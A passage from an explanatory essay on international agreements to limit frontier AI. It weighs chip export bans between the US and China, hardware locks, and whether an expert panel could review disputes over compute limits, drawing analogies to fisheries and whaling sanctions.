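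Suppliers may also become less willing to keep their own ban. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and a January 2026 US rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank study. US presidents were also reluctant to use trade sanctions against Norway over whaling, even though far less money was at stake.

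A supply ban would thus restrain China more than the United States. This weakens the treaty as well as the sanction, because China would have little reason to join an agreement whose main penalty could not be used against its rival. Mutual controls might be fairer. For example, Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would keep chips working only with approval from several countries, though they leave this option out of their draft. Both governments would have to trust the locks before relying on them.

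### Would a panel have the evidence and the authority?

A South Pacific panel could not fully trace the fish on one Russian ship. A panel on AI would face harder questions, and most of the evidence would belong to the state under review or its companies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no objection procedure, but it would produce records that a panel could use. Before any training run above 10²² computing operations, a developer would have to give the treaty's technical body supervised access to its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. These records would not reveal a training run that a state had hidden.

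*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that governments might reject an expert council's view of AI risk because they weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently, or because they are more or less cautious. It suggests asking experts narrower questions. A panel reviewing objections could decide whether inspectors had counted computing operations correctly, or whether an alternative measure covered the same models, and leave the choice of limit to governments.

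Even a narrow ruling would depend on the losing state's consent, as it did with Russia over jack mackerel and Japan over whaling. A leading AI state might accept a ruling about how to count computing operations. If the ruling would end its lead over a rival, the panel would have the best chance of getting the state's consent if the rival had to obey the same limit and inspectors could prove that it did.
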